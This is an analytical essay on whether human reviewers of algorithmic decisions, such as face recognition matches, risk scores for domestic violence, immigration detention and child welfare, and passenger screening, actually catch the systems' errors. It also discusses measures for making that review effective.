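Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved making decisions than in those that involved creating something, such as text.

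*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which automatically adds new experiments on generative AI as they appear, estimates the average gap at 0.35 standard deviations. It draws on a different set of studies, so its estimate does not prove that people have become worse at working with AI, but the gap has persisted as AI has improved.

Human review of accurate systems may still be justified, because these averages mostly measure overall performance, which in a matching task counts a missed offender and a wrongly accused person equally. A reviewer who checks a match before an arrest can usually only veto it, and that can protect innocent people even if the reviewer is less accurate than the system.

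Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and that reviewers behave like Howard and colleagues' volunteers, rejecting 28% of the right matches and 75% of the wrong ones. The number of mistakes would rise from 50 to about 280, because the reviewers would discard 266 correct matches. By this usual measure they would make the system much worse, but they would also reduce the number of innocent people whom police pursue from 50 to about 12.

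Whether this is a good trade depends on the crime, on what else the police can do, and on whether reviewers would catch 75% of the errors. They could catch far fewer, because an accurate system's wrong matches are likely to be the closest lookalikes.

### Why the results differ, and what they mean for arrests

Some of these experiments found that people deferred to the machine, some that they followed it selectively, and others that it made little difference. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people followed an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. By that standard, Howard and colleagues' volunteers showed no automation bias either, because human and machine labels swayed them equally. But an officer who defers equally to algorithms and colleagues can still arrest the wrong person because of an algorithm's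 error.

The tasks also differ in what reviewers can draw on besides the algorithm's output. A volunteer comparing two strangers has only the faces and the label, so the label can influence the decision. A police officer or a recruiter has experience and prejudices, and follows advice that fits them. A judge has the defendant's record and may hardly need the score. This suggests that reviewers defer most when they know least about the case. A face analyst with two photographs and a patrol officer with an alert on a phone are both in that position.

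People also tend to miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Experimenters usually make half of the pairs mismatches, because with a lower rate they would need thousands of trials to collect enough of them. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people missed about 25% of mismatches at that rate, but nearly 50% when only 10% of pairs were mismatches. White and colleagues mention an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, which would make mismatches far rarer than in any of these tests. The officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno may also have seen very few wrong matches before.

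The rarity of true matches can also work in the suspect's favour. An analyst who sorts raw candidate lists sees mostly innocent people and may get into the habit of rejecting candidates. A second examiner, who sees only the matches the first approved, may get into the habit of agreeing. The two would then need separate tests, even if they were equally skilled.

The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. Stewart and Kukucka paid their participants $2.65, and a wrong answer could not send anyone to jail. Analysts whose mistakes could jail someone might take more care and reject more doubtful matches. But they might also accept more, for fear of letting a robber go or having to explain why they overruled the software. The passport officers in White and colleagues' study had professional pride at stake and still did no better than students, but they too were taking a test.

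Laboratory conditions are also easier than police work in some ways and harder in others. Passport photographs are much clearer than a still from a shop camera, but a forensic examiner may have weeks to compare two faces, not 18 seconds. The share of errors people catch in any of these experiments is therefore not an estimate of how many wrong matches a police department stops.

The largest gap in the face experiments is what detectives do after a match. Nearly all of the experiments end when somebody accepts or rejects a face, but the wrongful arrests in Detroit, Jacksonville Beach and Fargo also depended on what investigators did next. None of the experiments had participants decide whether to request phone records, interview the suspect or apply for a warrant.

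## Records of reviewers at work in systems already in use

Records from systems in daily use cover officials with real caseloads, but most show only how often reviewers override the system. That rate may be low because the system is good or because the reviewers are passive.

There are a few ways to tell these apart. Observers can follow each alert until the police find out who the person is. A second team can reassess a random sample of cases. Occasionally a software fault leaves a record of both the output officials saw and the output they should have seen.

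### Officials who nearly always agree

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers ask her questions and enter the answers into VioGén, software that scores her risk of further violence. The score determines how closely the police protect her, so the most dangerous error is a score that is too low. At the lowest levels officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

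Officers can raise the score if they think the risk is greater, but Zurita Bayona (2014) found that they kept it in 95% of cases. People often credit this figure to a 2024 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, but the audit was citing the 2014 study. Spain's interior ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had made more than five million assessments since 2007. That is a fair criticism of the audit's own findings, but it does not affect the 95% figure.

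The figure alone cannot show whether the officers were passive. But according to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. VioGén does not become more accurate when officers are busy, so if the pattern is real, some of them are probably accepting scores they would otherwise have questioned.

Overrides do not always correct errors. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low. The officers reduced the rating to "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without making further enquiries. In 2020 Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. The officers' change would still be counted as independent judgement in an override rate.

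The government has since overhauled the system, after questions about VioGén's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), dates from 15 January 2025. It accompanies a new version of the software, VioGén 2, and abolishes the "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. The four remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme, and each carries compulsory protective measures, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). Officers can therefore no longer downgrade an active case from "low" to "not appreciated". The 95% figure predates these rules by more than ten years, so it is poor evidence of how officers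 use the scores now.

Measuring how many wrong scores officers catch would be difficult even with full access to the data, because when a woman with a high score suffers no further violence, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Spain could instead have specialists reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the police score. Forensic teams attached to the courts already assess risk in some urgent cases. But The New York Times reported in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

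Overrides were even rarer in Polish job centres, where no coercion was involved. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The group attributed this partly to advisers' lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

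The Polish advisers also asked the unemployed person the profiling questions and recorded the answers. An adviser who disagreed with the likely result could change it by recording a different answer, and the log would show no override. The same is possible wherever the reviewer also enters the data, as Spanish police officers do. Staff may therefore be intervening even where the recorded override rate is very low.

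### When the agency adjusts the tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the recommendations its detention tool gives to officers. ICE introduced the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in about 2013. It estimates whether someone is likely to abscond or endanger the public and recommends what to do with them, and ICE officers make the decision. Robert Koulish and Kate Evans studied ICE's records and argue in *Manipulating Risk* that the agency repeatedly altered the tool in ways that favoured detention. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release.

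The New York Civil Liberties Union later sued over detentions by ICE's New York office. The group said that before the change, the office had released about 47% of people the tool rated as low risk, and afterwards about 3%. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person now had to go against the recommendation. Other policies also became stricter in 2017, so the software change may not explain the whole drop. But if officers almost always follow a tool that can only recommend detention, their agreement shows that the tool fits the agency's policy and is not evidence that it assesses risk correctly.

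An agency can also influence reviewers by making it more work to disagree than to agree. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for enforcement action, which can include removal from the country. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained, and the *Guardian* reported on in 2024, indicate that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation. But an official who is unsure about a case can save time by agreeing, so a low override rate in IPIC would partly reflect the extra work of writing an explanation. Other agencies could avoid this by asking officials for reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

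### Air passengers: a review that discards most matches

Reviewers of airline passenger data in the EU reject outputs far more often. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking details, known as passenger name records, to a national Passenger Information Unit. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with patterns that investigators associate with serious crime, such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

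Before the unit passes a match to the police or customs, a member of staff must review it individually "by non-automated means".

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU stated that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people identified by the software proved on review to be wrong matches. The court relied on a European Commission working document (2020), which gives the share of all passengers whom the software flagged and the share whom the units passed on. The rate of wrong matches calculated from its 2019 figures is slightly below five in six. Germany publishes its own counts.

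| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 matches | 1,960 people | 98% |
| Germany, 2020 | 78,179 matches | 5,347 people | 93% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 59% |

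The older German figures come from *Passenger data at German police* (2021), which explains that many matches were wrong because names were similar and bookings often lacked a date of birth. Reviewers also removed duplicates, so some of the discarded matches were not errors. The later figures come from two answers by the German government (Bundesregierung) to questions in parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). These figures count repeated matches for the same passenger and flight as one case. The figures for 2025 also include 76,204 referrals about objects, such as stolen documents, rather than wanted people. The fall from 98% to 59% therefore does not show that reviewers became less strict.

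These reviewers do more than approve what the software produces, but the share of matches they discard doesn't show what share of errors they catch. They may discard a correct match because the alert concerns an offence too minor for the directive, and they may let some wrong matches through. In 2019, the units passed on about 110 of every 590 passengers flagged across the EU. Suppose that 55 of those 110 were wrong matches and that every discarded match was an error. The reviewers would have caught 480 of 535 errors, or 90%, but half of the people they passed on would still have been wrongly matched.

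The German government reports how often officers met a passenger at the airport and confirmed that he or she was the wanted person. These confirmations led to 12,819 measures in 2025, including 1,556 arrests. The government does not report how often the passenger turned out to be somebody else, which would help measure the errors that reviewers miss. The Commission found a similar gap in another country, where the police thought they had no legal basis for telling the passenger unit what had become of individual cases, so the reviewers could not learn from their mistakes.

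### Why passenger review works differently

One reason is that these reviewers have more time. Airlines send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure, and Belgian law gives the unit 24 hours to check a match, so reviewers do not have to decide while a suspect walks past. Germany's unit had 100 posts in 2026. If the 2025 cases were divided equally among them, each post would handle about 11 per working day, compared with about 60 applications a day for the Australian passport officers in the face-matching experiment. The real number per reviewer is higher because some German staff have other duties.

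The reviewers may also have evidence beyond the software's match. A date of birth or document number can almost conclusively distinguish two people who share a name, but a second look at photographs of two lookalikes provides no comparable evidence. Because most matches are wrong, passenger reviewers, like analysts who sort raw candidate lists, may also get into the habit of rejecting them.

The CJEU's judgment also requires member states to set objective criteria for reviewers, keep records of the reviews, and provide enough staff and equipment. The unit must withhold a match if nothing in it could raise a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the police must prefer the reviewer's.

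The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. They reasoned that a reviewer might be unable to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the review pointless. The passenger must also be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the exact criteria during the administrative procedure. The ruling is stricter than the AI Act, which requires that reviewers be able to interpret an output but does not ban systems that learn.

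EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* drew a different conclusion from the same error rate, arguing that a system wrong about five people in six is unsuitable for fighting terrorism. The judges replied, in effect, that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows, and they pointed out that the screening had already identified some dangerous passengers.

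EDRi is right that this makes the scheme dependent on a check whose quality nobody has measured. EDRi (2020) had earlier criticised the Commission for relying only on information from member states, which operate the system. Still, a high error rate before review does less harm if the review is quick, nobody contacts the passenger, and the unit deletes its mistakes than if an officer has to stop people to find out who they are.

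### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses live face recognition in the second way. Cameras scan people in a street, software compares their faces with a watchlist, and an officer who receives an alert decides whether to stop the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the force's trial operations and published their observations in 2019.

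Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist and eight were. Because the researchers followed the alerts through to the stops, their figures allow a rough estimate of the error-catch rate. Officers caught at most 16 of 30 known errors, or 53%, and that assumes all 16 rejected matches were wrong. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, although the force presented the decision as the officer's own.

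The technology is now far more accurate than it was in 2019. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and received 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. It made 962 arrests. The exact number of false alerts depends on how the force classifies people whom officers never stop, but classification can't explain such a large improvement.

The improvement makes the officers harder to assess. They carried out about 200 operations that year and had ten false alerts, or roughly one in every 20 operations. Ten is too few to measure reliably how often officers catch errors, even if somebody recorded how an officer responded to each one. An officer may also work for months without seeing a false alert, which probably makes them easier to miss. The force could test its officers by adding false alerts to training exercises, where nobody would stop a member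 of the public.

Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The numbers are too small to establish the size of any bias, but they are a reason to keep looking. In *Bridges*, the judges required South Wales Police to check its software for bias. They also objected that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Officers make both choices before any alert, so even a perfect reviewer of alerts could not have resolved these objections.

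Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, brought the later challenge to the London force. In 2024 the software mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and police stopped him in central London. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026). An officer comparing faces is least likely to reject a false match between close lookalikes such as brothers.

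The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The force's commissioner called the ruling an important victory for public safety, but Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the legal issue was narrow. The judges had to decide whether the force's September 2024 policy had the "quality of law", meaning it was clear and foreseeable enough to limit police discretion, but not whether officers reliably notice wrong matches.

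The case did not properly test the argument about bias either. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* notes that the claimants brought no separate challenge under the public sector equality duty, on which the appeal judges had ruled against South Wales Police. The High Court described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal.

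### The fault in Allegheny County

The best measurement of real reviewers came about by accident, at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculated from public records. If the model predicted a high enough risk of the authorities later removing a child from the home, staff saw a message that an investigation was mandatory. They could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

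The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs. For example, a database query sometimes returned zero when a family had a history with the service. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far enough off to add or remove a mandatory flag.

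Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken flags and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, since 34% is the rate for both groups combined. Staff could tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, but they still followed most of the mistaken flags and overrode many correct ones.

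Staff did better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the displayed score made little difference to how likely staff were to investigate, even when the displayed score for removal from the home was more than 12 points too low.

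The investigations gave some independent support for these choices. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. The staff also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, although the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

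De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. Staff had heard the call and could open the family's records, so they could see history that the software had replaced with a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might rely on it more, but nobody has yet tested that in the county. The screen showed no explanation for the score. An explanation might have revealed the missing history, or staff might have trusted the explanation and stopped looking at the records.

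The study is limited because it measures a score's error against what the model would have produced with the right data, not against how much danger the child was actually in. Any error in the model itself would also appear in the recalculated score. The staff also had unusually good information for catching this fault, because the correct data were in the records they already used.

Other agencies could repeat the study cheaply. They would need to log exactly what the software displayed and what the official decided, and keep both records when someone discovers a fault. If an agency overwrites the wrong scores with corrected ones, it loses the evidence of how its reviewers responded to the errors.

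### Judges who depart from scores unevenly

In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff worsened existing disparities by following the mandatory flags less often for one racial group. Records from American courts are less encouraging. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release people before trial. The law favoured release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could decide otherwise.

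In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson found that the law increased releases only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. This is consistent with the early results of the Wisconsin trial, but a small average effect can hide large differences between defendants.

Alex Albright looked for such differences in Kentucky and found that racial gaps in detention grew after the reform. According to a summary of the results by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A statewide override rate would not show either pattern. Facts that the score left out may have justified some individual departures, but that seems less likely for a pattern that follows race among people with similar scores.

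Through these departures, officials could detain someone whose score supported release, so the freedom to override does not always protect the defendant. A rule that allowed officials only to veto coercive action would limit this harm, although they could still use the veto unequally.

An older study in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe, looked at how judges responded when people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. In Allegheny County, staff corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high. An average catch rate would hide the difference between these two kinds of error, and for coercive action the errors that matter most are those that make the person look more dangerous or more guilty.

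### Debts with little or no review

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agency removed a check that had supplied new information. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit claims with tax records to find people it had overpaid. The tax records gave a person's income for the year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If someone did not supply payslips or other details, the system divided the year's income evenly across fortnights.

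Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and could produce a debt she did not owe. Officials had previously done more to get wage details from employers before claiming money back, but the new scheme left claimants largely responsible for disproving the debt. In 2019, after collecting roughly A$750 million from about 380,000 people, the government accepted that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

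A reviewer who only repeated the calculation would have approved these debts, because the arithmetic was correct. Catching the error required either payslips or someone with the authority to question the method for all claimants.

When a system is wrong often enough, reviewers can catch nearly all its errors and still leave the state accusing almost as many innocent people as guilty ones. The audit of Michigan's MIDAS system found that 93% of the fraud accusations made without staff review were wrong, compared with 44% of those that staff reviewed. If the reviewed accusations had started with the same 93% error rate, 930 of every 1,000 would have been wrong. Reviewers who kept all 70 correct ones would have had to stop about 875 of the wrong ones, or 94%, to bring the error rate down to 44%. The starting rates probably differed, so this is not an estimate of how well the staff performed.

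## Ways to make review effective, and the evidence for each

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Detroit's police tightened their rules on face recognition in two steps. In August 2023, after Porcha Woodruff said they had wrongly charged her with carjacking, the police chief announced that officers would need evidence from outside the software that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to Fortune (2024). The second step was the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the settlement for four years, and the city may not weaken the new protections during that time.

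The main protection against a wrong face match is the rule that police need independent evidence before an arrest, because DNA or phone records can show that a match is wrong even when every face examiner would accept it.

Detroit also changed its lineups. A witness must now have seen the suspect in person, which rules out someone like the security contractor who picked Williams after watching a video. The lineup may not include the photograph that the search returned, and its pictures must date from around the time of the crime. Woodruff's lineup would have broken both rules, because it used the 2015 photograph that the software had found. But even with a newer picture, a witness may still pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit. The directive also tells officers to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, including other people from the face search. This makes the task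 fairer for a witness with a good memory, but it can leave Pat as the only person in the lineup whom software chose for resembling the robber.

Detroit's form could turn the evidence rule into a formality. It has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint hit, several kinds of phone and social media records, and "witness statements", plus three blank lines for anything else. A detective could tick "witness statements" because somebody described a man of about Pat's height. The two commanders who must approve the arrest would have to read the statement to notice how little it adds.

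A written rule also needs enforcing. The *Washington Post* found arrests without independent evidence at 15 police departments, most of which already had policies against such arrests. Detroit's settlement required the department's own Civil Rights Division to audit past cases within 180 days and to tell prosecutors about any arrest that rested only on a match, or on a match and a lineup. The ACLU (2024) noted in its summary of the terms that prosecutors could then tell the defence.

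The audit covers arrests up to August 2023, so it can't show whether officers follow the rules adopted since. To check compliance, Detroit relies on weekly reports to a civilian board. These must include the number of searches and leads and any confirmed violations, but need not include how many leads named the wrong person. An outside auditor could test compliance more directly by checking the files of a random sample of recent arrests that began with a face search for the independent evidence.

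### Hiding the software's answer

Reviewers can't defer to the software if they don't know which candidate it selected. If police analysts behaved like the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study, hiding a "same person" label would lead them to wrongly match 60 fewer of the 1,000 innocent lookalikes in the worked example of face searches, but also to miss 9 more of the 450 offenders.

A weaker version lets reviewers see the software's answer after they have recorded their own. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites experiments in which deciding first improved how people used algorithms. But Hua and colleagues' participants also answered first, and wrong advice still made their final answers less accurate, so recording a first judgement does little if the reviewer can then replace it.

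Hiding the score completely also has a drawback, since Mueller and colleagues found that people who could see it were more cautious about borderline matches. A police force could get some of both benefits by having the analyst judge the faces before seeing the score, which could then change a "yes" to a "no" but never the reverse. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, though it would be easy to add to a future one.

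Blind review is harder when the system sends only people it has flagged, because the reviewer can infer the software's answer from the case's arrival. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select (*Meaningful Human Intervention*, consultation draft, March 2025). If officials find grounds for suspicion in the random cases as often as in the flagged ones, they are probably reacting to a case being in the queue. The agency would have to keep these extra checks light, since the people chosen at random would have done nothing to prompt them.

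### Two reviewers who don't confer

The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second confirms or challenges the first, and reviewers who work in parallel without knowing each other's answers. Detroit's examiners work in sequence. The first finds a lead and takes it to a second examiner and a supervisor, who know that a colleague believes in it. In Howard and colleagues' study, volunteers gave a human's "same person" label as much weight as a computer's, so knowing the first examiner's view probably makes the second opinion less useful.

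Agencies can monitor whether two analysts work independently by counting how often they disagree. If the two analysts in the worked example both examined all 1,450 candidates and made independent errors, they would disagree on 501 of them, or 35%. If the second copied the first, they would never disagree. A very low disagreement rate is therefore a warning, although two analysts would also seldom disagree if both were excellent or if both were fooled by the same faces.

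An agency must also decide what happens after a disagreement. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes a formal tie-breaker and, where necessary, a referral to senior management. That makes sense for a grant application, but before an arrest it would be safer to treat a disagreement as a "no", because a manager who breaks the tie has the same two photographs and more reason to want the case solved.

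### Planting errors in the queue

Airport X-ray screening uses a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. According to the EDPS, this keeps people alert in a job where real threats are rare. Real errors are also rare for the officers in London who watch for false face recognition alerts, with about ten a year to find.

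The same technique would measure the error-catch rate. A police unit could slip known lookalikes into its analysts' work and count how many they reject. It would need many lookalikes to measure the rate precisely. An analyst who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. With 150 caught out of 200, the range narrows to between 68% and 81%. Smaller units could pool their results over a year.

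The choice of errors matters as much as the number. If the planted pairs differ obviously, as with a man in his twenties beside a man of sixty, nearly everybody will pass. The unit should use the close lookalikes that its own software returns, and include some correct matches. Planting many errors will make reviewers' results look better than their ordinary performance, because people notice more mismatches when mismatches are common.

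Britain's ICO and the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both recommend this kind of mystery shopping, and the EDPS checklist includes it as long as it harms neither the people whose data are involved nor the operators' performance. In a face search, avoiding harm to those people means withdrawing each planted match before it reaches a detective, because the lookalike is a real person. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. Reporting results for the whole unit and using individual scores for training might reduce this effect.

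### Reasons for both answers

Officials who use the British Home Office's IPIC tool can save time by agreeing with it, because they have to explain only rejections. Under the Dutch guidance, reviewers should be able to justify their decision whether they agree with the algorithm or reject its output.

Requiring written reasons for acceptances as well as overrides would probably remove some of the pressure to agree with the algorithm, but the evidence is thin. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. An agency could test this by requiring reasons for acceptances in a randomly chosen half of its cases and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in each half.

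Giving reasons becomes a formality when reviewers paste the same sentence into every case. An agency can detect this by searching for repeated text, and discourage it by requiring a detail specific to the case, such as one fact that counts against the match. Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno shows the limits of this remedy, because the officer gave detailed reasons for believing the casino's software and had an explanation for the driver's licence that contradicted the software's match.

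### Time and caseload

Reviewers need time to examine an algorithm's output, but agencies often buy software to save time. According to the EDPS, performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many staff processed notices without properly reviewing them.

The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. The Dutch authority declines to name an ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests that agencies run through the process with reviewers, using synthetic cases if necessary, to learn how long a proper assessment takes.

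Hua and colleagues' experiment supports giving people more time, but nobody in it saw the faces for more than ten seconds, so it doesn't show whether ten minutes is better than five. A police force could test this by giving analysts different amounts of time, then set the minimum at the point where extra time no longer increases the share of errors they catch.

Software can enforce a minimum review time by disabling the "confirm" button until the time has passed, but an analyst can read something else while waiting. A limit on the number of cases is harder to get around, because analysts who finish early get no extra work and so have less reason to hurry.

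### Telling the judge and the defence

Disclosure brings in people whose interest in the case differs from the detective's. Detroit's police must attach the face search report to warrant requests and give it to prosecutors in any charged case in which they used face recognition, even if the case no longer depends on it. Michigan Public reported that the settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers. But the directive itself covers only giving the reports to the county prosecutor, who was not a party to the settlement.

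Judges react to this information when they get it. The Cleveland judge excluded the evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert after learning what "an identification" had meant. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face search that had led to him, including the software's error rates. These cases show that disclosure can change a result, but they don't show how often judges who receive a search report refuse a warrant. Courts could measure that by comparing refusals before and after a disclosure rule takes effect.

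Detroit's report prints the same warning about unreliable matches on every page, and a judge who sees it in every application may stop reading it. Facts about the particular case are more useful. The form has a field for whether the person was in custody, which could rule out someone who was in prison during the robbery. It has no field for other evidence against the match, so a fully completed form could have left out Robert Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the unsuccessful search for his cars. A section headed "facts that point away from this person" would make such evidence harder to omit by accident and riskier to omit on purpose.

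### Penalties for the police

Under Detroit's directive, any violation is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. European regulators are more wary of punishing reviewers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says staff in Polish job centres rarely overrode the system partly because they were told in a handbook that it recorded every change.

These positions are compatible if people are penalized for breaking a procedure and not for making an honest mistake. An analyst who wrongly accepts a close lookalike needs training or a different job, but a detective who conceals a face search from a judge could easily have disclosed it. But automatic dismissal, even if limited to procedural violations, may make colleagues reluctant to report a violation and supervisors reluctant to confirm one.

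Excluding evidence gives police a reason to disclose a face search, but only in cases they expect to take to trial, and it works slowly. Almost two years after the detective in Tolbert's case wrote the affidavit, the judge found it misleading and excluded a pistol from the evidence in a homicide case. A legislature could make the incentive clearer by requiring courts to exclude evidence whenever police hid a face search from the judge. Defendants would then no longer have to prove that an officer was reckless. Some guilty people would benefit, as they already do under the exclusionary rule.

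### What European regulators look for

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm. The Dutch data protection authority groups its criteria under people, technology, process and governance. The final version of July 2025 kept that structure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The Dutch guidance also covers the police directive's rule on automated decisions.

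| | EDPS (2025) | Dutch authority (2025 draft) | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can override without fear of consequences | Allowed to overrule, and does so when necessary | Whether a reviewer's "no" stops the case |
| Information | Enough to evaluate the decision | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm lacks | Which records reviewers open |
| Competence | Expertise, and training on past failures | Understands the algorithm and could decide without it | Accuracy on test cases with no output shown |
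| Time | Enough for the task | Enough for the context; no fixed unit | Minutes per case, cases per shift |
| Motives | Fitting intentions | The person's interests, not only the organisation's | Little directly, but auditors can inspect targets |

Most of the measurements in the last column describe the conditions for review. A reviewer could have authority, files, training, an hour per case and good intentions, and still accept most close lookalikes. The 2026 checklist does include the "error detection rate" among the figures that managers should see. But the EDPS presents the checklist as a tool for self-assessment and sets no minimum rate, so an institution that caught only one error in ten could satisfy this item by measuring the rate.

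### Proof before adoption

Green would require agencies to prove that oversight works rather than assume it does. An agency would first have to show that the tool is acceptable. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. It could not use an untrustworthy algorithm for a decision that needs a lot of discretion.

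If the agency still wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because this is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if the tests showed that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it. It would also need a plan for monitoring how staff use the tool afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

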